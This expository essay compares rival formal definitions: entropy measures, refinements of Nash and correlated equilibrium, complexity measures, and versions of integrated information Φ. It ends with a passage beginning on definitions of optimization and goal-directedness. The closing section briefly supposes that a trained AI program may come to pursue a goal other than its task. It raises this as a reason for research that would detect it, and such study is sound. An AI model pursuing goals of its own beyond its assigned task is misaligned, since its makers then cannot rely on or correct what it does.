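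*The Generalized Boltzmann Distribution* (2019) concludes from a theorem that Gibbs's and Shannon's formula gives the thermodynamic entropy only for a system in equilibrium with a reservoir. Tsekov (2026), in *The Entropies*, argues that Shannon's formula suits a body in contact with a heat bath but not an isolated one. Frigg and Werndl report that the isolated case gives the right formula for an ideal gas, up to a constant, so if Tsekov is right, the failure can't lie in the ideal-gas figures. *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) distinguishes the concepts because thermodynamic entropy is tied to energy and depends only on a material's state. It also says that no textbook explains which kinds of information to include in entropy.

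### Who knew the formula already?

The physicists' definitions of entropy were never independent. Boltzmann wanted to derive the second law, so he was looking for something that behaved like Clausius's entropy. Gibbs published after Boltzmann, and according to Goldstein and colleagues, Boltzmann's formula presumably inspired his. Boltzmann's and Gibbs's agreement with Clausius is still good evidence, because heat measurements could have contradicted it.

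Shannon started from a different problem, but he knew the physics. In 1948 he noted that his formula had the form of entropy in statistical mechanics, and he cited a textbook on the subject. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver (1949) reports that von Neumann traced Shannon's work back to Boltzmann's remark that entropy is related to "missing information".

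In a famous story, von Neumann also supplied the name, telling Shannon that he would always win a debate because "no one knows what entropy really is". The story comes from a 1971 article by Myron Tribus and Edward McIrvine, which *no one knows entropy* transcribes. Tribus was recalling a conversation with Shannon in 1961, more than a decade after the naming. By the time Robert Price interviewed Shannon for a 1984 article, he had heard another version, in which Shannon thought of the word himself and only wanted reassurance. The story is poor evidence about who chose the name, but that question doesn't matter much, because Shannon's own remark shows that he knew of the formula.

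Shannon derived the formula for entropy rather than simply copying it. He showed that any measure of uncertainty has this form if it varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total when we split a choice into stages. But he said that his theory didn't need this theorem, and that the real justification for the definition lay in its consequences.

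Shannon's formula agrees with Boltzmann's largely because it in effect counts the likely messages. If a coin lands heads a tenth of the time, its entropy is about 0.469 bits per toss, and of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of 1,000 tosses, only about 2⁴⁶⁹ are at all likely to occur. Jaynes used the theorem behind this result to show that Gibbs's formula counts the likely microstates of a large body. The formula appears in both subjects because both involve counting the likely arrangements of many parts, so it would appear in both even if messages had nothing to do with heat.

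### More entropies

Shannon's third condition, about splitting a choice into stages, is the least obvious. Alfréd Rényi dropped it in 1961, keeping only the weaker requirement that the entropies of independent choices add up, and found a whole family of measures:

Hq = log₂(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q),

where q is positive and not 1. As q approaches 1, we get Shannon's entropy back. For the source that sends A, B, C and D, Shannon's entropy is 1.75 bits, while q = 2 gives about 1.54. As q approaches 0, the value approaches 2 bits, which just reflects the number of letters.

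If all the options are equally likely, every member of the family gives the same value. Each would therefore give R ln 2 for our expanding gas when we treat the microstates as equally likely before and after the expansion. So the example that made the four entropies look like one concept doesn't distinguish Shannon's formula from infinitely many others.

Constantino Tsallis proposed another family in 1988, (1 − Σ pᵢ^q)/(q − 1), which gives up additivity as well. With q = 2, one fair coin has an entropy of 1/2 and two independent coins have 3/4 instead of 1. Frigg and Werndl note that Tsallis proposed a way to derive the main distributions of statistical mechanics much as Jaynes had done, and that others have tried the same with Rényi's measures. If these derivations work, Jaynes's derivation is no reason to prefer Shannon's formula.

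## Equilibrium in games: rival refinements and correlated equilibrium

Nobody has a test for definitions of rational play comparable to the measurements of heat that can show a definition of entropy is wrong. In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others will do, and they face the same problem. Game theorists wanted an exact account of how rational people play when they expect one another to be rational. John Nash gave the best-known definition in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A strategy may be mixed, meaning it assigns probabilities to several actions. Nash proved that if we allow mixed strategies, every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium.

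Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why anyone should expect the others to play an equilibrium. In a two-player game, each player has a reason to play their part only if they believe the other will do the same. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, avoid this circularity by supposing that an established way to play already exists, perhaps because all game theorists give the same advice. If the advice is not an equilibrium, some player who expects the others to follow it has a reason not to. This is a good argument for Nash's definition, but it relies on more than the players expecting one another to be rational.

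### An incredible threat

Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market that one firm controls. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the firm gets 3. If it enters, the firm can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or start a price war, which leaves each with -1. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the firm shares. In another, the newcomer stays out because the firm plans to fight. Planning to fight doesn't lower the firm's payoff if the newcomer stays out, but if the newcomer entered, the firm would do better to share. Nash's definition allows this second equilibrium even though the firm's threat is not credible.

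Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection as a remedy in 1965. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a separate game, including parts the players never reach. When players move in turn and see every move, we can find such an equilibrium by backward induction, working back from the last choices to the first.

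In 1975 Selten introduced another refinement, based on mistakes. Suppose that each player picks every action with at least some tiny probability, if only by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one pattern of mistakes, it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. If the newcomer might enter by mistake, planning to fight lowers the other player's expected payoff, so the refinement rules out the non-credible threat.

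Roger Myerson noticed in 1978 that some patterns of mistakes are odd. In this game, both players choose A, B or C at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| C | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

If both play B, neither gains by switching. Suppose each player picks A by mistake with probability e, and C with the same probability. Then A earns e − 9e = −8e on average, while B earns −7e, so B is the better choice and the equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. But picking C by mistake lowers a player's payoff by about 7, while picking A lowers it by almost nothing. Myerson's proper equilibrium requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. If C has probability e² instead, A earns e − 9e² and B earns −7e², so for small e A is the better choice, and both playing B is not proper.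 If we remove C from the game, both playing B isn't even trembling-hand perfect, so an option that neither player wants can change which equilibria meet Selten's definition of trembling-hand perfection.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined sequential equilibrium for games in which players don't see everything that has happened. It specifies players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Whenever a player moves, their strategy from there on must be the best one given their beliefs about earlier moves. Those beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes's rule gives when every player has a small chance of making mistakes, as that chance shrinks to zero.

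Sequential equilibrium still allows strange interpretations of unexpected moves. Suppose a stranger at breakfast is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. A strong stranger prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche. The stranger gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight. A bully watches the stranger's choice and wants to fight only if the stranger is weak. In one sequential equilibrium, both kinds of stranger choose quiche, and the bully leaves them alone but would fight anyone who ordered beer, believing that only a weak stranger would order it. But a weak stranger already gets 3 and could get at most 2 by ordering beer, while a strong one gets 2 and could get 3. Under the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and Kreps published in 1987, the bully should therefore take a beer drinker to be strong, which eliminates this equilibrium.

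### Where the refinements conflict

Every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, and every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In games with several moves, the implications of trembling-hand perfection depend on when players can make mistakes. If they can make a separate mistake at each move, a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. If they can make a mistake only once, when choosing a complete plan for the game, trembling-hand perfection doesn't guarantee subgame perfection.

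An example by Jean-François Mertens shows that the two kinds of mistake can lead to opposite advice. Two people vote secretly on which of them should do an easy task, and each gets a payoff of 1 if somebody does it correctly. If both name the same person, that person does it. If each votes for himself, one of them is chosen at random, and if each votes for the other, a third person does it and never gets it wrong. Whatever the other voter does, no plan is better than voting for oneself and then doing the task correctly. But if people can make mistakes at every move, they have to allow for their own later mistakes. The voter more likely to get the task wrong should then vote for the other, and if they are equally likely to, both should. So an equilibrium that allows for mistakes at every move requires at least one voter to follow a plan that is never better than some other plan and is sometimes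 worse.

Refinements also differ on what players should infer from a surprising move. Suppose Ann can end a game with 2 for each player or continue. If she continues, she and Bob separately choose one of two places to meet. Meeting at hers gives her 3 and him 1, meeting at his gives her 1 and him 3, and missing each other gives both 0. Subgame perfection allows Ann to stop because she expects they would meet at Bob's place. But if she continues, Bob can reason that she gave up a guaranteed 2, which makes sense only if she thinks he will go to her place with probability at least 2/3. He should therefore go there, and Ann should continue. This reasoning from past moves is called forward induction.

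Backward induction ignores how the players reached a given point, and it is unclear whether rational people should do the same. Suppose Ann can stop with payoffs of 2 for her and 1 for Bob. If she continues, Bob can stop with 1 for her and 4 for him. If he continues too, Ann can stop with 4 for her and 3 for him, or continue and end the game with 3 for her and 6 for him. Working backwards, Ann would stop at her last move, so Bob would stop before that, so Ann stops at once. If she continues anyway, it is unclear whether Bob should still expect her to stop later. If he now thinks she will continue with probability above 1/3, he does better by continuing, and Ann gets at least 3 instead of 2. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether backward induction follows from common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone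 knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) attributes this disagreement to different views on how players should revise their beliefs after a surprise.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) proposed that a good solution should, among other things, satisfy backward induction, exclude any strategy if another does at least as well in every case and better in some, and depend only on the table of strategies and payoffs, not on how the sequence of moves is drawn. No method of picking a single equilibrium can meet all their requirements in every game, so they picked sets of equilibria. They called a set stable if the game still has an equilibrium near the set after any sufficiently small pattern of mistakes, and no smaller set within it has this property. But some stable sets contain no equilibrium that satisfies backward induction. *On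 the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) met all the requirements with a new definition, which considers small changes made directly to the players' best replies instead of mistakes.

Game theorists who proposed a new refinement knew the earlier ones and usually started from an equilibrium that seemed unreasonable but that the earlier ones allowed. Each refinement therefore has good examples in its favour, but the refinements were not independent attempts at the same definition. Nobody has found an analysis of rational play that shows which refinement is right when they conflict.

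### A signal for chicken

In 1974, Robert Aumann allowed more equilibria instead of fewer. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Swerve | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In a third, each swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and driving on earns the same, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3.

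Suppose a device chooses one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to drive on knows the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. Their combined average is 10, which is more than any mixture of the Nash equilibria can give them (about 9.33 at most).

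A correlated equilibrium is any probability distribution over combinations of actions that players would obey in this way. Suppose p(j, k) is the probability that the first player does j and the second does k, and h(j, k) is the first player's payoff. Then for every action j and every alternative q,

Σₖ [h(j, k) − h(q, k)] p(j, k) ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for the second player. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, with the added restriction that the players' actions are independent.

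That restriction makes equilibria much harder to find. For two players with ten actions each, a correlated equilibrium consists of 100 probabilities that satisfy 180 of these linear inequalities, and linear programming can find one in polynomial time. If the actions must be independent, each p(j, k) is a product of two unknowns, so the inequalities are no longer linear. In the 2000s, computer scientists proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for two players. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution because a path through a huge network must end somewhere, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. A polynomial-time method for finding Nash equilibria would give one for every problem in PPAD, and no such method is known. This is a reason to doubt that people always reach a Nash equilibrium in large games, but it doesn't show that the definition is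 wrong.

### Separate routes to the same inequalities

In his 1987 paper, Aumann argued that correlated equilibrium follows from treating other people's choices like any other uncertain event. In his model, each possible state of the world includes what every player does. The players start with the same probabilities for these states (a common prior) and then receive different information. If it is common knowledge that each player chooses the best action given their information, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

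Aumann called this "embarrassingly easy" to prove. A driver may choose to swerve in several cases, each with different information. Swerving is at least as good as driving on in each case, so it is at least as good on average over all the cases in which the driver swerves. That average gives one of the inequalities above. The probabilities describe what the other players don't know, so no device has to send signals and nobody has to choose at random.

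The theorem is weak evidence that separate ideas converge, because Aumann wrote both the definition and the derivation, and he pointed out that his 1987 model is formally identical to his 1974 model, with information about the world replacing signals. Hillas and Kohlberg mention that Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle also argued, in 1990, that correlated equilibrium expresses rationality better than Nash's definition. Nau and McCardle started from the requirement that nobody who bets with the players should be able to make a guaranteed profit.

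Research on learning led to the same inequalities without a common prior. In 1997 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied players who forecast one another's actions over many rounds. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the other driver swerves in about 70 per cent of the rounds for which the forecast is 70 per cent. If players always choose a best reply to calibrated forecasts, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

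Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a simpler method in 2000. Suppose two drivers play chicken 300 times, and each of the three outcomes without a crash occurs 100 times. The first driver swerved 200 times and earned 100 × 6 + 100 × 2 = 800. Driving on in those rounds would have earned 100 × 7 + 100 × 0 = 700, so the driver has no regret about swerving. If both had swerved all 300 times, each would have earned 1,800 but could have earned 2,100 by driving on while the other swerved. In Hart and Mas-Colell's method, players switch from their last action to another with a probability proportional to their regret at not having always made that switch in the past. If everyone does this, all regrets shrink towards zero. When no player has regrets, the past frequencies of the outcomes satisfy the inequalities for correlated equilibrium.

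Aumann's players need extensive common knowledge, while players in the learning models need to know only their own payoffs and the history of play. But the learning theorists already knew about correlated equilibrium and were looking for methods that lead to it. Their agreement with Aumann is also easy to explain, because in both theories no player can gain by replacing one action with another every time they choose it. The learning results are still informative, since it was not obvious that such simple methods would work.

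### What expecting rationality implies

Common knowledge of rationality, without a common prior, leads to a weaker concept than any of these equilibria. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently published the same definition of it. They delete every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' strategies, then repeat the step with beliefs restricted to the strategies that remain, until there is nothing left to delete. The strategies that survive are called rationalizable. In chicken, both actions survive, since each is the best reply to expecting the other driver to do the opposite. Two rational drivers can therefore crash if each expects the other to swerve.

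Rationalizability also has several equivalent definitions, provided that players may believe that other players' choices are correlated. The rationalizable strategies are then those left after repeatedly removing any strategy that does worse than some other strategy, possibly mixed, whatever the other players do. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) also showed that rationalizability is equivalent to a refinement of correlated equilibrium in which players may have different priors. Nash equilibrium is not equivalent to any of these.

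Bernheim and Pearce required beliefs about different opponents to be independent, which matters when there are at least three players. Suppose Charles chooses among x, y and z. He gets 3 from x if Ann goes up and 3 from z if she goes down. He gets 2 from y if Ann goes up and Bob goes left, or if Ann goes down and Bob goes right. Otherwise he gets nothing. If he thinks these two combinations are equally likely and the others impossible, his expected payoff is 2 from y and 1.5 from x or z. But if he believes Ann and Bob choose independently, at least one of x and z is better than y, whatever probabilities he assigns. Bernheim argued that rationality gives Charles no reason to expect a correlation. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that Charles may know Ann and Bob choose separately but be unsure how people generally play such games, in which case learning what Ann did would tell him something about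 Bob.

In 1995 Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that if two players each know the game, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also assumed a common prior and common knowledge of everyone's expectations. Common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash play, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Critics ask how players who choose at the same time could know one another's expectations. A shared history or custom could sometimes explain it, but that explanation again relies on an established way of playing.

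Even then, the theorem is about what people expect, not what they do. Suppose both drivers know that each expects the other to swerve with probability 2/3. These expectations form a Nash equilibrium, but each driver is indifferent between swerving and driving on, so both may drive on and crash.

### The common prior and the single game

Aumann admitted that the common prior is the one part of his model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach. He defended it by arguing that people with different information can reasonably assign different probabilities, but people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. He contrasted probabilities with tastes, since we can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is but not what we should like.

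He also showed what can happen without a common prior. In one of his examples, whatever one player wins the other loses, and each has a single, obviously best way to play. If the players may have different priors, both can ignore it and each can expect to win 3 from the other on average, though they can't both be right. Aumann concluded that allowing different priors hides the conflict between the players and makes the theory largely uninformative. This is a good reason for economists to assume a common prior, but it doesn't show that rational people must have one. Frahm (2016) denies in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* that Bayesian rationality has to lead to correlated equilibrium. The economist Hedoin considers the implications of Bayesianism for games unclear, and proposes to explain the common prior by symmetric reasoning between the players instead.

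The learning results avoid this dispute but don't explain how to reason in a single game. Two drivers who meet only once have no past frequencies or regrets to guide them. Even over many rounds, the theorems guarantee only that long-run frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. They don't determine which equilibrium, and the frequencies may keep moving within the set. The methods also ignore how an action now can influence an opponent's later play. A driver who expects to meet the same opponent again may drive on today, at the risk of a crash, so that the opponent will swerve tomorrow.

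## Measures of complexity and integrated information that disagree

Measures of complexity conflict even over ordinary objects such as a record of coin tosses, whereas refinements of Nash equilibrium mostly conflict over games built to separate them. *Measures of Complexity* (2001), by the physicist Seth Lloyd, lists about forty measures and groups them by whether they concern how hard an object is to describe, how hard it is to create, or how organized it is. A long random string is hard to describe but easy to create by tossing a coin, so measures from the first two groups can disagree about how complex it is.

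### Four measures and three strings

The length of the shortest program that outputs a string measures how hard the string is to describe, while logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s, measures how hard it is to create. A string's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one. Bennett argues in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) that measures based on entropy miss the kind of complexity that simple processes gradually produce in nature, and that computing time is a better guide.

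Measures of organization are meant to separate an object's pattern from its noise. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. Moshe Koppel's sophistication makes a similar idea exact. We split a description of a string into a program and some data, and require their combined length to be within a fixed number of bits of the string's shortest description. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that allows this. The program must halt on all data. Otherwise we could always use a universal machine as the program and put everything specific to the string into the data, and no string would be sophisticated.

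James Crutchfield and Karl Young's statistical complexity applies to a process that produces symbols, not to a single string. We count two pasts as the same state if they lead to the same predictions, then take the Shannon entropy of the states. A process that alternates between 0 and 1 is in each of two states half the time, so its statistical complexity is 1 bit.

The table compares three strings of n binary digits. To keep the scores simple, we give the machine n for free.

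| Measure | All zeros | Coin tosses | Digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | constant | about n | constant |
| Logical depth | about n steps | about n steps | at most n times a power of log n |
| Sophistication | constant | constant | constant |
| Statistical complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 if the digits behave like coin tosses |

Theorems establish the scores for zeros and for all but rare sequences of coin tosses. A typical record of coin tosses has low sophistication because a program that copies its data is enough to produce it. For π, short programs exist and known methods are fast, which proves the upper limits on its scores. But nobody has proved that its digits take much longer to produce than the same number of zeros, or that they occur with the same frequencies as coin tosses.

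Logical depth, sophistication and statistical complexity all give low scores both to strings of zeros and to random coin tosses. This agreement is weak evidence that they capture complexity, because they were designed to give those scores. Program length, by contrast, gives its highest scores to random strings, though Marcolli points out in *Notions of Complexity and Information* that these have no effective complexity.

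It is harder to test sophistication on strings that should score highly. Such strings exist, but every consistent formal system has a limit, and it can't prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds that limit. Such a proof would also show that the string has no short program, and the system can't prove that beyond a certain program length. So nobody can produce a clear example for checking the definition, like the one Ackermann's function provided for primitive recursion.

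### Where depth and sophistication agree

Koppel proved that sophistication is equivalent to a form of depth for infinite sequences. For finite strings, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) reports that Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved that a coarse version of sophistication differs from another form of depth by at most a constant multiple of log n. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves a similar result for ordinary sophistication, if the allowance of extra bits can also change by a logarithmic amount.

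These results for finite strings use busy beaver depth, which replaces a running time t with the smallest k for which BB(k) is at least t. Here BB(k) is the longest time that any program of k bits can run before halting. A program needs only about log₂ n bits to state the number n, and it can then run for 2ⁿ steps. On this scale, running times of n and 2ⁿ steps therefore differ by at most about log₂ n, which is within the theorems' tolerance. The two measures agree only if we ignore the difference between a calculation that takes a second and one that would outlast the universe, a difference that Bennett's original measure captures.

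In 2010, Nihat Ay, Markus Müller and Arleta Szkoła found that a string whose effective complexity is above a certain threshold must have enormous logical depth, but a string below the threshold can have any depth.

Even measures of the same kind of difficulty can disagree. According to *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011), counting the steps a parallel computer takes gives a measure close to logical depth, but not to thermodynamic depth, which is based on entropy rather than computation.

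### What phi measures

Lloyd's measures serve many purposes, so measures meant for a single purpose might agree more. In 2004, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* summarizes it as the claim that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of information. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the information in a whole system beyond what its parts contain separately.

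Suppose components A and B each hold a 0 or a 1 and swap values at every step. If all four earlier states were equally likely, we can work out the earlier state from the current one, which gives us 2 bits of information. A's current value alone gives us no information about its earlier value, and the same is true of B. The whole therefore contains 2 bits more than its parts. If each component kept its own value instead, each part would contain 1 bit and the difference would be 0. In a larger system, we look for the division into parts that loses the least information.

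Tononi and his colleagues have changed the definition of Φ several times. In 2004, Φ depended on how a network was connected but not on its current state. The 2008 version measured what the current state reveals about the previous one, so Φ could vary from moment to moment. Version 3.0, published in 2014, also measured what the current state reveals about the next one, and took the smaller of the values for causes and effects.

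Suppose a coin toss sets component A's value at each step, and component B copies A's previous value. A's previous value can be inferred from B's current value, but neither component's current value gives any information about its own past. The 2008 formula assigns this system 1 bit of integrated information, while version 3.0 assigns it 0 because B never affects A.

Version 3.0 also began comparing probability distributions with the earth mover's distance, which treats them as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced this distance with another. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that Version 4.0 also separated several quantities. One determines which parts of a system are conscious, a structure of causes and effects describes what the experience is like, and Φ adds up the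 integrated information across that structure. Because Φ is now a sum over many parts, it is on a different scale from the earlier values, and we can't compare a Φ from 2008 with one from 2023.

### Hundreds of ways to define it

In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classified the possible definitions. Each approximates a system by two parts that don't affect each other and measures how bad the approximation is. There are five ways to construct the approximation, four choices of which states to compare, three assumptions about what we know of the current state, and seven measures of the difference, for a total of 420 combinations.

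These choices can determine whether the result is zero. In Tegmark's example, light-sensitive cells in the eye affect the rest of the brain, but the brain doesn't affect them. Ignoring this connection makes our predictions of the brain's future worse, but not our predictions of the cells' future. A measure that compares predictions for the whole system is therefore positive, while one that compares predictions for only the cells is zero.

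Tegmark also found that two of the five approximations are identical and that all five are exact when the parts are separate. But they can give different values for how integrated a connected system is. Requiring a few attractive properties left him with only a handful of measures, though requiring different properties would have left different ones.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested six measures on simulated networks. The simplest network has two components, and each one's value is 0.4 times the sum of both components' previous values, plus random noise. The noise in the two components may be correlated, for example if part of it comes from a common source. The paper's formulas give the following values, in bits, for three of the measures.

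| Measure | Uncorrelated noise | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum information | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The first two measures are both versions of the 2008 formula, and they are equal if all earlier states are equally likely. They differ when we use the frequencies with which states actually occur, because stochastic interaction then also counts the correlation between components at a single moment. Shared noise increases that correlation without making the components affect each other more. Of the other three measures, two fall towards zero as the noise becomes more correlated, and one doesn't change.

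Mediano and colleagues also compared six networks of eight components. All six measures ranked the fully connected network last, and most ranked a ring with one-way connections first, although a standard index of network structure ranks that ring last. The measures agreed better on the order of the networks than on the values, but even the order depended on the strength of the connections. With weaker connections, two networks designed to have high whole-minus-sum information overtook the ring. No two measures agreed consistently across all the tests.

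These simulations show that measures based on the same idea can respond to the same change in opposite directions. They don't show that either the 2008 or the 3.0 version of Φ is wrong, because both versions use discrete states and treat all earlier states as equally likely, whereas the simulations used continuous variables and observed frequencies.

### Does phi have a value?

Integrated information theory treats Φ as a physical property like mass or charge, so its value shouldn't depend on an observer's choices. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) argues that version 3.0 of the theory fails this requirement in three ways. It needs a distance between states, but components with more than two states have several reasonable ones. It assumes that all earlier states are equally likely, which makes no sense for a quantity with no upper or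 lower limit. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one.

The last assumption can fail when we describe a system coarsely. Suppose a number rises or falls by 1 at random at each step, and we record only whether it is above 100. At 101, it has an even chance of falling to 100 at the next step, but at 110 it can't leave the range that soon. The record "above 100" therefore doesn't determine the probability of the next record. If the number has no limits, we can't fix this by treating all its possible values as equally likely.

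Tegmark notes that one can often restore the assumption by including some of the past in the definition of the current state. But Φ is supposed to be the highest value over every possible way of dividing up space, time and the states of the components, so if the formula gives no answer for even one of these divisions, the maximum is undefined.

Version 4.0 no longer needs a distance between states, but Barrett and colleagues say that the other two problems remain. They conclude that Φ has no defined value for a brain, and that nobody has computed it for any real physical system. Researchers who claim to have approximated Φ in brain data have calculated proxies, because a quantity with no defined value can't be approximated.

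The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than during wakefulness, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. These results are good evidence that the index tracks consciousness, but rival theories can also explain them, and they don't support one formula for Φ over another.

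Adversarial experiments don't settle the choice either. In a large one published in 2025, supporters of integrated information theory and of a rival theory agreed in advance on predictions about where and when brain activity would occur. Testing those predictions didn't involve calculating Φ.

### Aaronson's grid

A definition of integrated information can yield a value that is wrong. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to integrated information theory in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* because simple networks can have a very large Φ. His examples included expanders, networks in which separating any two large parts requires cutting many links. Expanders are useful in error-correcting codes, and nobody had thought they were conscious.

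Aaronson says in *Integrated Information Theory* that Tononi replied with 14 pages accepting the conclusion. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he says Tononi added that a plain square grid of XOR gates is enough. A two-input XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. If n gates form a square, cutting it in half severs about √n connections, and Φ is also about √n. A million gates would give a Φ of about 1,000, and we can make Φ as large as we like by adding gates. Pruss (2024) notes in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that this works even if every gate always stays at 0.

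Aaronson used a simplified formula instead of the one in version 3.0 of integrated information theory, but Tononi treated the difference as minor. He compared the grid's experience to staring at a blank wall. His supporters have since argued that the overlaps between regions of a grid match the overlaps between places in our field of vision, and that a grid would therefore experience empty space.

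Barrett and colleagues reply differently, suggesting that consciousness be described by several quantities, such as the average of Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid has a high average Φ, but its contents never vary and their structure is simple, so its consciousness is minimal. This makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but only by giving up Φ as a measure of how much consciousness there is. Barrett and colleagues themselves say it is unclear what aspect of experience Φ captures.

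Bennett had rejected the ability to perform any computation as a measure of complexity because it doesn't distinguish a system that is merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which such behaviour has occurred. One could object to Φ for the same reason, since an inactive grid can have a large Φ.

### Several concepts, an immature one, or none

There is a good case that "complexity" in general covers several concepts. Gell-Mann and Lloyd say it would take a great many measures to capture all our notions of complexity, although they think effective complexity is closest to what people usually mean. Cosma Shalizi's *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010) separates the difficulty of describing a system from the difficulty of learning a model of it. Measures in bits and measures in running time can rank two strings differently without contradicting each other, because they measure different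 quantities.

This explanation doesn't work for the versions of Φ, which were all meant to measure the same thing. Their disagreement could instead mean that the theory is immature. λ-definability later proved correct, although Gödel was right to reject it as a definition in 1934, when nobody had given a convincing argument for it. Tononi starts from what he takes to be essential features of experience, so his theory at least has the beginnings of a direct analysis, but it doesn't yet lead to one formula. Barrett and colleagues say that even a repaired version would need a proof that no other formula fits the theory's axioms.

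The most pessimistic view is that there is no definite concept to capture. Shalizi's *Complexity Measures* quotes Rolf Landauer, who in 1988 praised thermodynamic depth as one of the few proposals in the field that were "not conspicuously vacuous". The case for this view is strongest for amounts of consciousness. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* asked what it would mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a fully awake person. If we have no answer, we can't say whether a measure has got the amount right. Tononi made this problem worse in his reply to Aaronson by keeping the formula and rejecting the ordinary judgement that could have counted against it.

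Complexity is in a better position because people share some judgements about it. Most would agree that half-stirred coffee, with its swirls of cream, is more complex than coffee with the cream still on top or fully mixed in. That counts against program length as a measure of complexity, since it is greatest when the cream is fully mixed and the particles' positions are most random. The example doesn't help us choose between sophistication and logical depth, since both are supposed to be low before and after stirring. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* simulated the mixing but used neither measure, because nobody knew an efficient way to approximate them. Instead, it measured how far a blurred picture of the cup could be compressed.

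## Definitions of optimization, goal-directedness and agency compared

The versions of Φ disagree although they all belong to one theory of consciousness. Optimization, goal-directedness and agency have no central theory, and philosophers and AI researchers have offered many exact definitions of them. To optimize is, roughly, to bring about outcomes that rank unusually high by some standard. A goal-directed system does this in pursuit of a goal, and an agent is something that acts for goals. A program trained for one task may come to pursue some other goal, and exact definitions would help its makers find this out before they run it.

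### Three accounts of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, measured optimization by improbability in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank the possible outcomes by preference and count how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power, in bits, is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

A result in the best thousandth scores about 10 bits, and each halving of the target adds one more.

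The formula assumes that we know the preferences, but any result is the best possible under some set of preferences. If 30 coin tosses come out in a jumbled order, a mind that wanted exactly that order would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore adds that supposing a goal must shorten our total description of events. Stating the jumbled order as a goal takes 30 bits, which is no shorter than reporting the tosses. He also requires that there be no simpler description that leaves out goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, and attributing a goal to the coin adds nothing.

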